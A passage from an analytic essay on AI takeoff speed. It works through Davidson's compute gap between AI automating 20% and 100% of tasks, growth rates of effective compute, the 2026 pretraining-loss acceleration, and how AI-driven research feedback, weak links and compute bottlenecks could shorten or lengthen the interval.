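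Training data may explain much of the unevenness. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), an economic model, assumes that cheaper compute and better algorithms raise AI's productivity equally in all tasks, so differences between tasks come from how much data each has. It also assumes that people do better where examples are scarce and AI does better where they are abundant. On that view, the last tasks to be automated would be those with little data, and more compute alone might do little to automate them. This is a problem for any gap measured only in effective compute. Davidson's model leaves data out, and he suggests that a fuller one might use a combined gap that developers could cross with more compute or better data.

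The case for comparative advantage seems stronger, because AI's abilities are already very uneven. This unevenness makes a gap of only one or two OOMs look unlikely, unless partial automation is so difficult that AI has to be good at nearly everything before it can readily do 20%. We can't infer from it how far above two OOMs the gap is.

### Placing the tasks between 20% and 100%

The gap fixes two points on a curve, and a model also needs to know what AI can do in between. Davidson interpolates. On the straight line that GATE uses, with a gap of *G* OOMs and a start at 20%,

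share of tasks AI can do = 20% + 80% × (OOMs since the start ÷ *G*)

With Davidson's four OOMs, AI reaches 50% of tasks after 1.5 OOMs and 90% after 3.5. The straight line implies that the last fifth of tasks takes the same additional scaling as any other fifth, and no evidence supports this.

A long tail of hard tasks would bend the curve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research in this way. Each proportional improvement in AI technology removes the same proportion of the tasks that only people can do, so their share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. To see what such a tail does to the gap, suppose that every OOM halves the share of work that AI can't do:

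| OOMs since AI reached 20% | Straight line, four-OOM gap | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.9% |

The long-tail curve is ahead for the first three OOMs and then falls behind. It never reaches 100%, so the gap can only be measured from 20% to some lower figure. Going from 20% to 95% takes four OOMs, reaching 99% takes a little over six, and reaching 99.9% takes almost ten. A forecaster who expects a long tail has to decide how much of the work counts as "virtually all", and that choice can matter more than any of the evidence about brains or benchmarks. The curve's shape also affects how quickly the gap is crossed, because AI that can do more of the research early on can help more with the rest.

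### GATE's gap fraction

*GATE* doesn't set the gap directly as a number of OOMs. Its user chooses a "FLOP gap fraction", which is the gap divided by the whole distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to full automation:

gap fraction = (log *C*₁₀₀ − log *C*₂₀) ÷ (log *C*₁₀₀ − log *C*₂₀₂₅)

Here *C*₁₀₀ and *C*₂₀ are the effective compute needed to automate 100% and 20% of tasks, and *C*₂₀₂₅ is the compute of that largest run. A fraction near zero means AI automates almost nothing more until it can automate everything, while a fraction of one means automation starts to rise immediately.

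The default requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP and the starting run is 5 × 10^25, so about 11 OOMs remain. Epoch AI assumed that AI would begin to automate a substantial share of new tasks after another decade of scaling, or five OOMs. This leaves six:

6 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.55

The paper gives the default as 0.52 in one place and 0.55 in another, which changes the gap by about a third of an order of magnitude. Its suggested range of 0.4 to 0.8 corresponds to gaps of roughly four to nine orders of magnitude, higher than Davidson's one to eight.

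GATE's gap also starts at a different point. Its formula refers to 20%, but the simulation measures the gap from when automation first rises above its initial level, 10% by default. On a straight line from 10% to 100%, AI reaches 20% after one-ninth of the distance, so a six-OOM gap in GATE is about 5.3 OOMs from 20% to 100%. The initial 10% also isn't comparable with Davidson's percentages. Epoch AI based it on the share of world output spent on computing and on a study of automation between 1987 and 2017, so it includes work that ordinary computers took over long ago. Davidson's 2020 weights leave that work out.

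Expressing the gap as a fraction of the remaining OOMs has the advantage that the gap shrinks automatically when the training requirement is lower. If the requirement is 10^33 FLOP, about seven OOMs remain, and a fraction of 0.55 gives a gap of about four. Davidson has to build in the connection between the gap and the training requirement separately.

Epoch AI calls its evidence for the default gap of six OOMs weak. The five OOMs of growth per decade behind it appear to count only physical compute, while the requirement is in effective compute. Adding the 0.4 OOMs a year that GATE cites elsewhere for better algorithms raises growth to nine OOMs per decade, which reduces the gap to two. The six-OOM default therefore shouldn't count as independent support for a gap larger than Davidson's.

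### Newer evidence from real work

Since Davidson's report, researchers have tested AI on a much wider variety of work, but their results do little to narrow his range. In the broadest test, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*) gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from US jobs and asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers. Across all models, 60% of the answers were good enough to use without changes.

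The researchers found that AI improves at all tasks together, rather than mastering them in sudden waves that move from short tasks to long ones. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long, and in roughly half of the job families, task length made no measurable difference. Success rates also varied only moderately between families, from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a text component.

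This is mild evidence against a very large gap. If the length of a task barely affects whether AI succeeds, long tasks may not need the several OOMs of extra training that the argument from horizon length suggests. But the time a task takes isn't the same as the time between pieces of feedback in training, and the sample leaves out many of the tasks that are hardest for AI, the high ground in Moravec's landscape. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks in which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This excluded tasks for which AI seemed useless, which are the ones that would make the gap large. The 60% also doesn't mean that AI can readily do 60% of tasks, since an employer can't hand over a task if two in five answers need more work.

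The study also raises a problem for effective compute, which treats larger training runs and better algorithms as interchangeable. Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length. If that pattern holds generally, the number of OOMs between 20% and 100% automation depends on whether developers get there with larger models or better algorithms.

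Tadepalli estimates how quickly the share of AI research tasks that only people can do is shrinking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Tadepalli combines the growth of this horizon with the distribution of task lengths, assuming that a few tasks are extremely long. For instance, if the share of tasks longer than a given time halves whenever that time doubles, every doubling of the horizon halves the share left to people.

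His central estimate implies that each doubling of total research effort cuts the human-only share by about 60%. Under his main assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, the ends of his 95% interval imply cuts of 15% and 90%. The method also depends on task length being a good guide to difficulty. It seems to be for the software and research tasks that METR uses, but Mertens and colleagues found that it is a much weaker guide for other work.

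A direct estimate of the gap would require plotting the share of tasks that AI can do against effective compute, which neither study does. Such a plot is becoming harder to make because, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, data on the training compute of individual models have been scarce since 2024. Researchers could use a general capability index instead of compute, but they would still have to establish what share of paid work each score corresponds to, and they would have almost no successes to measure on the hardest tasks.

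## Turning the gap into years at a human-driven pace

To convert the gap into years, Davidson first asks how fast effective compute would grow if AI gave no help with research or the wider economy. He compares this to a world where developers build AI systems but use them only for demonstrations.

### Why the growth rates add up

Because effective compute is a product of algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending, the growth rates of the three add when measured in OOMs:

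growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of computing power per dollar + growth of spending

A quantity that doubles every year grows by 0.30 OOMs a year, and one that triples grows by 0.48. If algorithms become twice as efficient in a year and spending triples while chips stay the same, effective compute grows sixfold, or 0.78 OOMs.

Davidson splits spending into two parts: what the world spends on AI computing, and the share of that computing that goes to the largest training run. His growth rates apply once investors and governments have "woken up" to AI's value, which he expects when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks.

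| What grows | Davidson's 2023 assumption | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first | 0.10 |
| World spending on AI computing | Doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
| Largest run's share of that computing | Roughly doubles every year, up to a cap | 0.31 |
| **Total** | | **0.65** |

He rounds the total to 0.7. (He describes the growth in the share as about threefold a year, but the rate he gives, 72% compounded continuously, is close to a doubling, and only a doubling fits his total.)

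The rates for algorithms and chips come from fitting past progress to past research spending. In the fitted model, each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while each doubling for algorithms yields only about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Yearly spending on chip research can jump quickly, but the cumulative total takes years to catch up, so he expects chips to improve slowly at first and then faster. The rate for world spending is a guess based on chip companies' revenue, how long a chip factory takes to build and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime.

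### Davidson's eight years

The largest run's share of the world's chips can rise quickly because a developer only has to buy or reassign chips that exist or are already in production. But the share can't keep rising. In 2023, Davidson thought it could grow by three to four OOMs, and he expected only one or two to be left by 2030. Once the share stops rising, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year.

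His toy calculation assumes that one OOM of this room is left when the interval starts. The other three OOMs of a four-OOM gap have to come from better algorithms, better chips and higher world spending:

(4 − 1) ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 years

He rounds this to eight. Effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year for about three years and by 0.4 after that, which averages a little over 0.5.

A two-OOM gap takes much less than half as long, because the largest training run's share of the world's chips is still rising throughout. At 0.7 OOMs a year it takes just under three years, and Davidson estimates two to three. A six-OOM gap takes 12.5 years by the same method. The interval is therefore shorter if AI needs relatively little training compute, both because the gap is smaller and because the largest run probably still uses a small share of the world's chips when the interval begins.

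Eight years isn't a cautious estimate, even on Davidson's own inputs. When he ran the Full Takeoff Model assuming no help from AI, its additional bottlenecks increased the time needed to cross the four-OOM gap to about 12 years.

### Recomputing with newer growth rates

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates from 2020 to 2025 data that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these come to 1.03 OOMs a year, twice Davidson's average. Nearly all of the difference from his early rate comes from algorithms, at 0.48 OOMs a year compared with his 0.14. For physical compute, the newer figure is 0.56 OOMs a year, and his assumptions about chips and spending imply 0.51 while the share is rising.

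Companies' spending on compute is still growing quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's is tripling every year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they don't show how fast the largest training run is growing.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest run keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, its share of new chips has to rise by more than 40% every year. Once that share stops rising, physical compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply, and total growth falls to 0.88 OOMs a year.

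| Gap | Davidson's 2023 inputs | Recent trend continues | Largest run's share stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 3 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 6 OOMs | 12.5 years | 5.8 years | 6.9 years |

At the newer rates, the four-OOM gap takes four to five years to close, before counting any help from AI. Growth falls by about 15% when the share stops rising, compared with almost half in Davidson's calculation, because chip production is growing much faster than he assumed.

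These figures are less precise than they look, mainly because nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at "several times per year" and gives no narrower figure, since published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, a four-OOM gap takes 6.7 years at the slowest of these estimates and 1.3 at the fastest. The extremes are probably wrong, but the evidence doesn't clearly favour threefold over twofold or fivefold.

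One direct test gives a lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's publicly known methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a gain of about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, closing the four-OOM gap would take almost five years if physical compute continued to grow at its recent pace.

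However, their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, millions of times less than a leading model, and many improvements bring large gains only at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Patel and Han themselves think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible.

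Scale-dependent gains also mean that the terms of the identity aren't independent, though it still holds as arithmetic. If developers stop making their training runs larger, some of the measured progress in algorithms stops too. A forecaster who assumes slower growth in spending should therefore usually assume slower algorithmic progress as well.

### The fall in pretraining loss

The table's rates for training compute and algorithms come from data that end in 2025, and OpenAI has since published figures that suggest faster progress. The new figures concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this loss and proposes that AI developers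 use the loss as a common measure for safety standards.

METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) then calculated how the trend had changed, using OpenAI's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown instead. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten, according to a Swedish news report (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

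The factor of seven is a poor multiplier for the growth of effective compute, though applying it would shorten a four-OOM gap to less than seven months. It compares 2026 with an unusually slow period at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During those years the industry's training compute and algorithms were improving at the rates in the table, so OpenAI's early loss trend is a poor baseline for them.

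In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up. In gw's view, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either half. From late 2022 to late 2026, loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate.

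If this average corresponds to the industry's 1.03 OOMs a year, and each OOM lowers loss by the same amount, the pace since February has been about 3.4 OOMs a year. At that pace, four OOMs would take 14 months. This calculation is crude, and the pace wouldn't last if it came from a burst of catching up.

Other evidence for a lasting change is mixed. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, and according to Techkoll, METR finds that the curve also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly. Anthropic and OpenAI used different test data, so their curves can't be compared directly. Two indexes that combine many capability tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces, and notes that the company admits its test sample is small.

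For now, this is a reason to give more weight to short crossings, especially for gaps of two or three OOMs that a brief burst could mostly cover, but not to replace the rates in the table. Some of the speed-up may come from AI's help with research. A forecaster who uses the 2026 pace in the human-driven calculation and then adds a speed-up from AI could count that help twice.

### What training compute leaves out

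Pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), shares the company's loss curve but stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage.

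An estimate of effective compute based on pretraining alone can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Such an estimate would have shown almost no progress between them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar effect across the industry. Three of its four capability measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A forecaster can include such gains by estimating how much more pretraining would have produced the same improvement and counting that amount as algorithmic progress. A forecast that leaves them out overestimates how long the gap takes to cross.

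Reasoning models also use more computing power each time they run, but Davidson's identity counts only the computing power used in training. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long answer, and that this could explain why capability scores and pretraining loss have moved differently. The capacity for long answers is growing fast. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

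If more computing at run time helps equally with easy and hard tasks, though, AI reaches both 20% and 100% sooner, and the time between them stays about the same. It shortens the interval only if it helps more with the tasks that AI masters last. That seems plausible for long research problems, where a model can try many approaches and check the results, but less plausible for work that AI can't do because it lacks experience of a particular workplace.

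Davidson's model leaves out data, which could slow the crossing instead. A shortage of training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks such as repairing software, could also slow it. If developers have to record thousands of examples of a specialised job, or build a realistic place to practise it, more chips may not save much time. Patel and Han's results make this more worrying because most of the efficiency gains they measured came from better datasets, and filtering the existing internet can only improve datasets so much. Pretraining progress could stall if AI-written text turns out to be a poor substitute, although Patel and Han say they have no particular reason to expect this.

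### Chips, money and power

The recent trend would have to continue for almost four years to cross a four-OOM gap, and spending may not be able to keep up. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to You, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If this kept quadrupling each year, it would reach about $640 billion a year in two years and $2.6 trillion in three, more than 2% of the world's current output. Davidson capped the largest training run at about 1% of world output. Anthropic's spending covers more than one training run, but its growth still seems unlikely to last through the interval.

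So far, revenue has grown just as fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It also notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. The two companies can keep financing larger runs from sales and outside investment as long as revenue keeps growing this fast, but each further tripling requires customers to spend hundreds of billions of dollars more.

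If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow only through better algorithms and cheaper chips. With algorithms tripling in efficiency every year and FLOP per dollar doubling every three years, effective compute would grow by 0.58 OOMs a year, and closing a four-OOM gap would take about seven years. If algorithmic progress also slowed to a doubling every year because training runs were no longer getting larger, closing the gap would take ten years.

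Chip supply is a softer limit, which the last column of the earlier table already includes. That column assumes sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Sustaining that growth requires new factories, which manufacturers will build only if they expect the demand to last.

Electricity could be the tightest constraint if data centres can't get it on time. Suppose the largest run draws 200 megawatts and its compute grows 3.6-fold a year, while chips do 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year. Runs of the same length would then need about 2.6 times as much power every year. After four years the largest would draw almost nine gigawatts, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. Developers could spread a run over several sites or make it longer, but making it four times as long would offset only about a year and a half of growth in power demand.

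All three limits matter more for a large gap than for a small one. A developer might cross a gap of two OOMs with chips, money and power that suppliers and investors have already committed, but crossing six would depend on factories and power stations that nobody has started to build.

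## Allowing for AI that speeds up its own development

Davidson's eight-year estimate assumes nobody uses AI for AI research. But AI that can do 20% of all cognitive tasks can also do some of the work of improving algorithms and chips. Those improvements let it take over more tasks, including more research tasks, so progress speeds up. How much time this saves depends on how much the remaining human work and the need for computing power to run experiments slow progress.

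### From a share of tasks to a speed-up

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 100 equally demanding tasks, with one person on each. AI then learns to do 50 of the tasks. The researchers move to the other 50, which now have two people each and go twice as fast. If AI keeps up on its own half, the laboratory does twice as much research. More generally, if AI does a share *x* of the tasks,

minimum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)

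Davidson treats this as a minimum because AI counts as having automated a task only if it at least matches what people would produce. It will soon produce much more, since developers can run many copies of it. The extra output is useful to the extent that more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. For example, unlimited AI programmers could test every idea a researcher has, including the bad ones, which would partly make up for a shortage of good ideas.

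Economists describe this with a substitution parameter, ρ (rho). At ρ = 1, extra work on one task fully replaces missing work on another. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest kind of work limits the total. If there is no limit to the AI labour available for the automated tasks,

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. One of the three factors of 1/(1 − *x*) comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks, and the other two come from the unlimited supply of automated work. If no amount of one task could make up for another, those two factors would disappear, leaving only the minimum.

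| Share of research tasks AI does | Minimum speed-up | Maximum speed-up (ρ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |

The speed-up depends on how many copies developers run. Davidson expects them to run many, because he thinks they will pay a lot for faster progress. He is less sure of ρ, and calls the evidence behind it only weakly relevant. The value chosen for ρ makes little difference at 20% automation but an enormous difference at 90%.

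### Crossing an eight-year gap

To turn these formulas into an interval, suppose AI's share of tasks would rise evenly from 20% to 100% over eight years without its help. With help, each small step takes only (1 − *x*) times as long at the minimum speed-up. The average of (1 − *x*) as *x* goes from 0.2 to 1 is 0.4, so

8 years × 0.4 = 3.2 years

At the maximum speed-up, each step takes (1 − *x*)^3 times as long. This factor averages 0.128, which shortens the interval to about one year.

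| AI's share of tasks | No help from AI | Minimum speed-up | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2 years | 1.4 years | 8 months |
| 40% to 60% | 2 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| 60% to 80% | 2 years | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 80% to 100% | 2 years | 10 weeks | 1.5 days |
| **Total** | **8 years** | **3.2 years** | **1 year** |

Nobody could go from 80% to 100% in a day and a half, since a leading training run alone can take three months or more. But even at the maximum speed-up, most of the year is spent on the first fifth of the tasks in the table, while AI's help is still modest. If everything after 60% took at least six months, the total would rise only from one year to about a year and a half.

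The calculation also applies the speed-up to every source of growth in effective compute, including spending. AI that does research improves algorithms and chips, but it doesn't directly give developers more money. In Davidson's eight-year calculation, a little under half of the growth comes from spending. If half of the growth came from spending and AI didn't speed up that half, the interval would be 4.2 years at the minimum speed-up and 1.6 years at the maximum.

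The calculation also assumes that researchers change tasks instantly and that AI's share of research tasks is the same as its share of all cognitive tasks. The second assumption probably makes the estimated interval too long, because AI research may be easier to automate than the wider economy. The calculation ignores diminishing returns, which make the interval longer.

At the newer growth rates, a four-OOM gap takes four to five years to close without AI's help, and the minimum speed-up reduces this to between 1.6 and 1.8 years. If AI was already making research 1.5 times as fast when someone measured the growth rate, the forecaster should remove that contribution before applying the formula.

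### The feedback in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's simulation drops most of these simplifications. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core consists of three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs. One covers goods and services, one chip research and one software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute.

The model advances in small time steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can do. It then calculates how much research and economic output people, machines and AI produce together. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending increase the effective compute of the next training run, and the cycle repeats.

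AI's help multiplies the effect of human investment. If companies double the people and equipment in chip research, and AI doubles what they get done, total research effort quadruples. AI raises spending much less, by speeding up economic growth. If AI raises growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

The model also includes tasks that neither people nor AI can do. In chip research and the wider economy, these tasks need machines and equipment, and in software research they need computing power for experiments. Davidson's estimate, which he calls a wild guess, is that unlimited copies of an AI that could do every cognitive task, with no extra equipment, would multiply economic output by about six and the speed of chip research by about 100.

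With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI's help cuts the simulated interval from about 12 years to about five, a factor of roughly 2.5. The simple formula for the minimum speed-up gave the same ratio, shortening eight years to 3.2. That makes 2.5 a handy rule of thumb, but the formula isn't strong support for the simulation. It leaves out diminishing returns, which lengthen the interval, and AI's ability to outproduce people, which shortens it, and these effects happen to roughly cancel.

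The simulated median of about three years already includes this feedback. A forecaster who starts from that figure shouldn't divide it by 2.5 again.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end of the interval. In the middle of Davidson's simulated range, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away. It doubles every 1.2 years when full automation is two years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away. FLOP per dollar follows nearly the same path. Progress early in the interval could therefore look fairly ordinary even if the model were right.

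### Diminishing returns to research

Doubling research effort speeds up progress by less and less over time, because researchers find the easy improvements first. For example, Davidson expects cumulative spending on software research to grow by about 25% a year. If AI suddenly doubled the effort that goes in each year, software would at first improve twice as fast as without AI, but only about 1.4 times as fast after two years and about 1.2 times after four. AI therefore has to take over more and more of the research to sustain the initial speedup.

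Researchers measure the returns to research effort with a number called *r*, which is how many times the quality of software doubles when total effort doubles. If quality doubles twice, for example, *r* is 2. Davidson's figure of 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending is an estimate of the same kind, although spending pays for computing power as well as people.

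The value of *r* matters most once AI does all the research. Better software then means more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows unless something else, such as the supply of chips, keeps growing.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three areas of AI by comparing the growth in published papers with the improvement in algorithms. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, then calculated how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if nothing else got in the way. They use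 the formula

growth rate of software quality ∝ *A*^(λ − β), with *r* = λ ÷ β

Here *A* is software quality, λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

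The evidence for an *r* above 1 is weak. The 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1. Counting papers in one area also misses ideas from other areas. Language models, for instance, rely on residual connections, a design feature that came largely from computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill tried another approach based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. They estimated continuous growth rates of about 0.85 a year for staff and 1.3 for computing, and gave computing two-thirds of the weight. With that weighting, research inputs grew at about 1.15 a year, while algorithmic efficiency grew at about 1.1. This implies an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

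These estimates of *r* could be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that algorithms improved during years when training runs were growing quickly, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from more compute. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after pretraining and because one outstanding AI researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

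AI's help would still be useful during the interval even if *r* were below 1. That threshold determines whether progress can keep accelerating on its own once AI does all the research. While AI does only part of it, companies are still hiring researchers and buying chips, and AI's contribution adds to that growth.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, and it seems to be rising. Here too, AI at that level can shorten the interval, but it couldn't keep progress accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

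### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding researchers can't replace it. Under Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for computing, if the number of AI researchers grew while the supply of chips stayed fixed, only a third of the usual benefit would remain. Dividing the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold for accelerating progress.

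The data don't show how serious the computing bottleneck is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly well. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they found that researchers and computing power are each of little use without the other.

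Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives some support to the more pessimistic assumption. He finds that the algorithmic advances that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and confirm. More efficient algorithms may not solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for both experiments and the largest training runs. Developers then train even better models, and the next experiments must scale up to match.

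But researchers don't always need full-size experiments. They already use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully or stop unpromising ones early.

The debate is mostly about whether software can improve explosively with a fixed supply of chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 for the relationship between research labour and compute, and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. With equal weights for the two inputs, which reproduces that figure, the formula is

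overall speed-up = (½ + ½ × *m*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *m* is the speed-up in research labour. With ρ = −0.5 instead, the ceiling is just four times the original pace.

Such a ceiling matters much less for the interval between 20% and 100% automation. Using the minimum speed-up for labour, the eight-year gap shrinks to 3.2 years if experiments impose no limit, 4.9 years with ρ = −0.2, and 5.2 years with ρ = −0.5. The need for experiments therefore adds about two years, but it makes little difference whether the ceiling is 30 or four, because for most of the interval AI does well under 90% of the research and its speed-up is far below either ceiling.

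At the newer growth rates, the same calculation gives an interval of roughly 2.4 to 3 years. This seems more realistic to me than the 1.6 to 1.8 years from the minimum speed-up alone, because leading companies already use so much of their computing power for experiments.

### The last tasks that need people

Research could also slow down because a few tasks still need people. For example, a computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Economists call such tasks weak links because they limit how fast the whole process can go. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can accelerate greatly only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

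Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the US economy. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines, and the tasks people still do increasingly limit total output.

Their results vary widely with how fast automation spreads. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their projection that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion may become visible some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to happen earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

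Davidson's formulas already include weak links. At his value of ρ, when AI does half of the research, no amount of AI labour can make research more than eight times as fast. He therefore disagrees with the more cautious economists mainly about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks.

In Tadepalli's model, better AI can make AI more efficient at tasks it already does or reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If the tasks complement each other, efficiency gains alone can speed up progress only so much, so lasting acceleration requires the human share to keep shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors, in which progress could accelerate explosively despite these bottlenecks if automation of both software and chip research advances quickly enough.

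A long tail of hard tasks makes the effect on the interval easier to see. Suppose again that each additional OOM of effective compute halves the share of tasks that only people can do, and that effective compute grows by half an OOM a year without AI's help:

| Assumption about AI's help | From 20% to 95% | From 20% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 years | 19 years |
| Minimum speed-up, no limit from experiments | 2.2 years | 2.3 years |
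| Minimum speed-up, experiments with ρ = −0.2 | 4.1 years | 5.9 years |
| Minimum speed-up, experiments with ρ = −0.5 | 4.5 years | 7.9 years |

If experiments don't limit the speed-up, going from 95% to 99.9% takes less than two months, because AI by then does almost all of the research. If they do, it takes about two to three and a half years. Each bottleneck makes the other worse, because hard tasks require many more OOMs and limited computing power keeps research from speeding up enough to reach them quickly.

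This table still assumes that AI automates the hard tasks in research at the same rate as hard tasks elsewhere. If AI never learned to choose good research questions, for example, the human share of research would stop shrinking, and the interval would be longer than any of the table's figures for AI-assisted research.

#### Evidence from coding

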